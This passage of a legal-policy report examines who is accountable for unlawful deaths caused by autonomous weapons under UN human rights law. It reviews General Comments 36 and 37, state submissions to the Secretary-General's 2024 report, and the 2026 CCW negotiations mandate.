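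A second objection concerns killings abroad. Article 2 of the Covenant obliges a state to respect the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long argued that both conditions must be met, which would exclude most foreign battlefields, and Israel also denies that the Covenant applies outside its territory. The Committee answers in paragraph 63 that a state has jurisdiction over everyone whose enjoyment of the right to life is under its power or effective control. This includes people abroad if the state's military activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner".

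Courts support part of this answer. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the Covenant applies when a state exercises jurisdiction outside its territory, but that opinion concerned occupied land, where control is much easier to show than in a single airstrike. The European Court of Human Rights, applying a different treaty, decided in 2021 that Russia had no jurisdiction over people killed during active fighting in its 2008 war with Georgia, but in 2025 it found jurisdiction over Russian attacks in Ukraine. Under the Committee's test, a state might also argue that nobody could reasonably foresee what an autonomous weapon's software would do, though that would be difficult if the army's own tests had shown the software confusing tools with weapons.

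Critics also point out that general comments are not binding, and the United States rejects the view that the Committee can settle what the Covenant means. The Committee relies on the treaty itself, because article 6 is binding and states may not suspend it even in war. This answers the objection well for the prohibition of arbitrary killing, but less convincingly for the advice not to field autonomous weapons until their legality has been established, because the Covenant's text contains no such condition.

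Enforcement is even weaker. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee, and China has not ratified the Covenant. Many families would have to rely on national courts, or hope that the Committee questions the government at its next periodic review.

General Comment 37 (CCPR/C/GC/37), the Committee's 2020 text on peaceful assembly, for which Heyns was the rapporteur, is stricter than General Comment 36. It says states must never use fully autonomous weapon systems for law enforcement during an assembly if these can apply lethal force to participants without meaningful human intervention, and it makes no exception for weapons that pass a legal review. A stricter rule is easier to defend in this setting because police may use lethal force only against an imminent threat to life, and someone has to judge whether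 each person poses one. However, the rule covers only lethal force at assemblies, so it leaves out the tear-gas machines that had worried Heyns in 2014.

### Companies and the Advisory Committee study

Other Special Rapporteurs discussed autonomous weapons briefly. Gerard Quinn, reporting on artificial intelligence and disability in 2021, raised concerns about whether AI-directed weapons could tell combatants from non-combatants. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, the rapporteur on counter-terrorism, supported a global prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons in 2023. Neither offered a new theory of who should be liable.

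The Human Rights Council returned to the subject in resolution 51/22 of 7 October 2022. It stressed that states have a duty to promote "adequate accountability" and legal transparency, and asked its Advisory Committee, a body of 18 independent experts, to study the human rights implications of new military technologies (UN Human Rights Council, 2022). This was a much more modest step than the moratoria Heyns had wanted.

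In their final study, A/HRC/60/63, which the UN Human Rights Council discussed in September 2025, the experts defined the military domain to include security forces as well as armies. They also noted that the new technologies are not always weapons. Software that recommends targets to a human officer could therefore raise the same questions as a weapon that attacks on its own. Third World Network reported that, in their February 2025 draft, the experts held that the whole life cycle of these technologies presents unique challenges for human rights. On this view, an inquiry into responsibility has to start with the design and sale of the system, well before launch.

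*General comment No. 36* also covers companies, through the duties of states. Heyns had considered companies mainly as possible defendants in civil suits. Under paragraph 22, a government must take appropriate measures to ensure that companies based in its territory or subject to its jurisdiction act consistently with article 6 where their activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on lives abroad. If a manufacturer in one country sold the weapon that killed the man with the pipe in another, his family might have a complaint against the army that launched the weapon and also against the manufacturer's government for failing to regulate the company.

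Companies have their own responsibilities under the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed in 2011. They should check whether their products are likely to contribute to abuses, act on what they find and help to remedy harm they have caused or contributed to. For a weapons developer, this could mean testing the software on images of people carrying tools, warning buyers about its error rate and keeping the data that investigators would need. But the Principles are not a treaty, so ignoring them is not in itself illegal. In its *PI submission on human rights implications of new and emerging technologies*, Privacy International told the Advisory Committee that the line between military and civilian technology was increasingly blurred. This makes the checks harder, since a firm may not know that its image-recognition software will end up in a weapon.

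Individuals who might bring claims gain the least from this approach. It also poses the least risk to individuals who might be defendants. Corporate checks may leave records of what an engineer or executive knew, but a prosecutor would still need a crime to charge that person with.

In its *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5* (2025), India's Permanent Mission in Geneva took note of the study and recalled that India had expressed concerns about the topic at earlier sessions.

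### Volker Türk's call for prohibitions

In a June 2026 speech reported by AFP (2026), the High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, said that autonomous weapons "cannot become a licence for atrocity crimes" and that states had to update their legal frameworks "to require human control and ensure accountability".

Türk was more specific on 13 November, three days before the CCW's Review Conference opened. Global Issues reported that he called for a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice. He also wanted a ban on weapons whose functions and effects human users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control.

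These proposals go further than *General comment No. 36*, which still allows a state to use an autonomous weapon once its legality has been established. Türk's first prohibition would cover a weapon designed to pick out fighters in a town, however accurate it was, so the army in the pipe case could not lawfully have launched its weapon. His second prohibition would also cover weapons aimed at vehicles or buildings. The requirement that users be able to explain a weapon's effects matters particularly for investigations, because an army that can explain an attack in advance is more likely to be able to account for it afterwards.

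Such a treaty would also simplify the case against the state, since a claimant could rely on the use of a banned weapon without showing that the army's precautions were inadequate. It would make individuals easier to prosecute only if states also agreed to make using such a weapon a crime. Whether any of Türk's proposals become law depends on the governments negotiating in Geneva.

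## The Secretary-General's treaty call and what states said about responsibility

In *A New Agenda for Peace*, a July 2023 policy brief for member states, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that the governments negotiating in Geneva conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. It would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the recommendation and quoted Guterres's warning that, without specific rules, these weapons "pose a direct threat to human rights and fundamental freedoms".

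Read literally, the first part of the proposal covers only weapons that fail both criteria. A weapon that no human controlled, but that could reliably tell fighters from civilians, would only be regulated. Elsewhere in the same brief, Guterres used broader language, writing that international law should prohibit machines that can take lives "without human involvement". Global Issues' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025) reports that he used the phrase "without human control" in May 2025. It is therefore unclear whether his treaty would have banned the weapon in the hypothetical pipe case, which had passed its tests but mistook a civilian for a fighter.

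On 5 October 2023, Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly appealed to world leaders. UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that they wanted negotiations to start and to finish by 2026. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the proposed treaty would prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can predict. Such a ban would remove some of the cases where blame is hardest to assign, since a court can hardly punish a commander for something nobody could have foreseen. It would help less with a weapon whose error rate is known. For example, an army may know that its software mistakes a tool for a weapon one time in a thousand without knowing which civilian it will kill.

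### Resolution 78/241 and the 2024 report

In resolution 78/241 of December 2023, the General Assembly asked Guterres to collect governments' views on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems of autonomous weapons, and on the role of humans in the use of force. It did not specifically ask who should be held responsible for unlawful deaths, so a government that did not address this may still have a position on it.

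Guterres published the results in July 2024 as A/79/88. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, some of them joint, and another 33 from organisations and other contributors. India and Russia sent their views despite having voted against the resolution.

Paragraphs 32 to 35 of the United Nations report summarise what states wrote about accountability. States stressed that humans remain responsible throughout a weapon's life cycle and cannot transfer accountability to a machine. Several emphasised command responsibility, which they took to cover all force used under a commander, "whether exercised by a human subordinate or a machine". States also noted that individuals can face disciplinary proceedings or prosecution, and several added that states are responsible for internationally wrongful acts.

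The summary does not name the states behind each position, and "the view was expressed" may refer to a single government. One view reported this way was that accountability is possible only through human control, and that those who authorise force must be able to predict and explain its effects. Austria's submission makes the same argument in very similar words.

Guterres gave his own conclusions in paragraphs 88 to 93. He found "widespread recognition that human control is essential to ensure responsibility and accountability". He repeated his call for a treaty by 2026, described the autonomous targeting of humans as a moral line that must not be crossed, and urged states to ratify the Geneva Conventions, their Additional Protocols and the main human rights treaties. He did not say whether the state, an individual or both should answer for an unlawful death, and he did not mention command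 responsibility.

Control plausibly supports accountability, because commanders who must be able to predict and explain what a weapon will do cannot easily plead ignorance afterwards. But control does not establish a guilty mind, since an officer who understands a weapon well can still make an honest mistake with it. The word "widespread" also obscures a serious disagreement: Israel, Russia and the United States all objected to treating human control as a general legal standard.

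### Twelve submissions compared

The table compares the submissions of ten governments and two organisations. The United States, Palestine, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch sent longer papers, which the annex reproduces in shortened form.

| Submission | Who should answer | Is existing law enough? | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Humans, especially those who authorise force | No | Binding bans on uncontrollable systems and on some that target people, with rules for the rest |
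| China | Not specified | Uncertain | A legal ban on "unacceptable" systems and risk measures for others |
| India | Not specified | No call for new law | Work from the experts' agreed conclusions and avoid parallel sets of rules |
| Israel | Not specified | Yes | More talks on how existing law applies |
| Japan | Commanders and operators in a human chain of command | Needs clarifying | Effective rules agreed by consensus, which need not be binding |
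| Pakistan | The humans in control, and states | No | A new CCW protocol, with duties to investigate and provide redress |
| Russia | The official who orders the weapon's use; also states, developers and manufacturers | Yes | Voluntary exchanges of views and good practice |
| United Kingdom | States, commanders and operators | Yes | An authoritative statement of existing law and good practice |
| United States | Not specified | Yes | Draft articles that explain how existing law applies |
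| Palestine | Not specified | No | A binding instrument, with a moratorium on development until then |
| ICRC | Places duties on the weapon's user | No | Binding bans on unpredictable and anti-personnel systems, with limits on others |
| Human Rights Watch | Individuals, though it sees major legal hurdles | No | A treaty requiring meaningful human control, negotiated outside the CCW |

### Who should answer

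Austria, Japan and the United Kingdom all wrote that humans cannot pass their responsibility to a machine. The parties to the CCW had already endorsed this idea in 2019 as one of eleven guiding principles. Courts would not have tried a machine even without this principle, and it leaves open which human should be held responsible.

Russia opposes new rules, but it gave one of the most specific answers about responsibility. It said that responsibility for using an autonomous weapon lies with the official who assigns the weapon's task and gives the order, and that this official must have the necessary knowledge and skills. The United Kingdom said that states are responsible for their wrongful acts and that individuals are accountable under criminal law. For systems in service, it places accountability on trained operators and on commanders at every level.

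In the pipe case, both answers make the officer who sent the weapon into the town responsible, but neither shows that this officer committed a crime. The British submission seems to use "accountability" broadly enough to include military discipline, which superiors can impose without proving a war crime. Discipline is a form of accountability, but the Human Rights Committee generally does not consider it sufficient when a death may have been unlawful.

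Fiji doubted that operators could easily be held responsible, because they do not directly control when, where and against whom the weapon applies force. Ireland wanted responsibility to extend to developers and manufacturers. It also asked for a clear line of human responsibility between the reason for deploying a weapon and the direct consequences of its use. Costa Rica proposed mechanisms to trace a system's actions back to human decision-makers.

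The states that applied command responsibility to machines went beyond existing law, because the rule applies only when a human subordinate commits a crime. States could amend the rule, as Heyns had suggested, but describing it more broadly does not change it. Moldova recognized this problem and warned that autonomous weapons could undermine command responsibility and thereby shield commanders from possible war crimes charges.

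Some governments also doubted that the state itself could be held responsible. Cuba argued that fully autonomous weapons would prevent any effective assessment of state responsibility, and Pakistan raised problems of attribution. This doubt is hard to accept as a general legal claim, because a state answers for its armed forces whatever weapons they use. It is more convincing as a point about evidence, because after the kind of anonymous or clandestine operation Pakistan mentioned, such as a targeted killing abroad, the victim's family might not know which government to accuse.

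Cuba wanted a treaty to prohibit any system that prevents the attribution of responsibility, a conclusion close to the one Heyns had reached in 2013. Israel's submission contains the best legal answer to this reasoning. Israel distinguished the rules that govern attacks, such as the prohibition on targeting civilians, from concepts such as responsibility, control and predictability. It argued that these concepts may matter in the law of state responsibility or in criminal law, but that states should not treat them as rules of humanitarian law or base weapons bans on them.

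Israel is largely right about the existing law, but states could still agree on such a ban in a new treaty. Israel's argument also offers little to a victim's family, because Israel does not say in its submission who should be held accountable when an autonomous weapon is used unlawfully.

### Whether existing law is enough

Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. They also expected military benefits that could protect civilians. The United States repeated its 2013 point that armed forces already used such weapons, and argued that these weapons can be more precise than those that cannot select targets. Russia thought autonomous weapons could reduce mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state. If these states are right, there may be fewer unlawful deaths, but greater precision does not determine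 who is responsible for those that still occur.

The United States had drafted articles with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Under these articles, a combatant's reliance on a weapon's autonomous functions must be in good faith, take account of the information available at the time, and be consistent with due diligence. The soldier in the pipe case would probably meet that standard, because the weapon had been tested. If the soldier's commanders had been equally careful, there might be no breach of humanitarian law for anyone to answer for. This position is coherent and treats the dead man much as the law treats the victim of an honest human mistake. The outcome would depend heavily on how courts interpreted "due diligence", especially if earlier tests had revealed the weakness.

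Pakistan answered the argument that existing law is enough by saying that states would never have needed the CCW's protocols on particular weapons if it were sufficient to say that humanitarian law applies to every weapon. The ICRC made the stronger point that states disagree about what existing law requires and need new rules for legal certainty. The submissions show this disagreement. Austria considers that autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently control would violate humanitarian law, while Israel denies that international law contains any requirement of human control over weapons.

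China is harder to classify. It doubted whether existing law was adequate and was willing to agree to a legal ban on "unacceptable" systems, modelled on the protocol against blinding lasers. In a 2022 working paper it had listed five characteristics of such systems, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can teach itself new functions. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would cover few weapons that an army would want to buy. It would not cover the weapon in the pipe case, for example, if a soldier could switch that weapon off.

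Palestine had the opposite concern, that a definition could let states avoid the rules by adding a token human action. Its example was a person who presses a button after the weapon is activated, without considering the legal or moral consequences. Palestine called this a "nominal human input" and wanted the law to treat such a weapon as autonomous. The proposal also matters for responsibility, because without it a government could claim that the person who pressed the button decided to kill, even though that person had no real decision to make.

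Most of the treaty proposals follow what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which bans some weapons and limits others. According to *Artificial intelligence and international security*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, support for this approach has grown, but states still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier. Like Türk's proposals, these bans and limits would help a case against a state more than one against an individual. Human Rights Watch asked for national legislation to enforce the treaty, and Pakistan wanted each state to set up a mechanism to investigate suspected violations and provide redress. Pakistan's proposal is closest to what the Human Rights Committee already expects after a suspicious death, and would probably help victims' families the most.

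### The 2026 deadline passes

In resolution 79/62 of December 2024, the General Assembly called for informal consultations in New York, which took place over two days in May 2025. Countries outside the CCW could take part, but the consultations were not treaty negotiations. Fiji counted 109 states in favour of a binding instrument in its 2024 submission, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 130 by August 2026. That month the ICRC (2026) described the Geneva experts' draft as a robust framework for a binding instrument. It said the aim was to prevent the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not to ban all of them. The December 2025 version of the draft did not rank the responsibilities of states and individuals.

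On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that 163 countries voted in favour and nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States had hardened its position since 2023, when it voted for resolution 78/241. The majority asked only for "an instrument", a term that covers a political declaration as well as a treaty.

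The parties to the CCW were due to decide on the next mandate at their Review Conference in November. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028, leading to a "draft protocol". Seven countries from different regions had suggested a faster timetable of 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. According to Løvold, the United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

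Guterres addressed the conference by video on 16 November 2026. Global Issues reported that he urged delegates to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". In 2023 he had asked states to finish a treaty by 2026.

The conference ran into the early hours of 21 November. Its president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, announced that the parties had agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The parties settled on "elaborate" after some countries objected to "negotiate". Thöni expected the work to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate.

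The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward in a statement reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Stop Killer Robots, quoted in The New Indian Express, called the mandate "watered-down" and said it set no clear path to a binding instrument.

The change of verb is probably less important than it looks, because the General Assembly has also used "elaborate" when it wanted a binding treaty, as with the UN convention on cybercrime. Dropping the word "protocol" matters more, because an "international instrument" could be the voluntary guidelines that the United States and Russia prefer.
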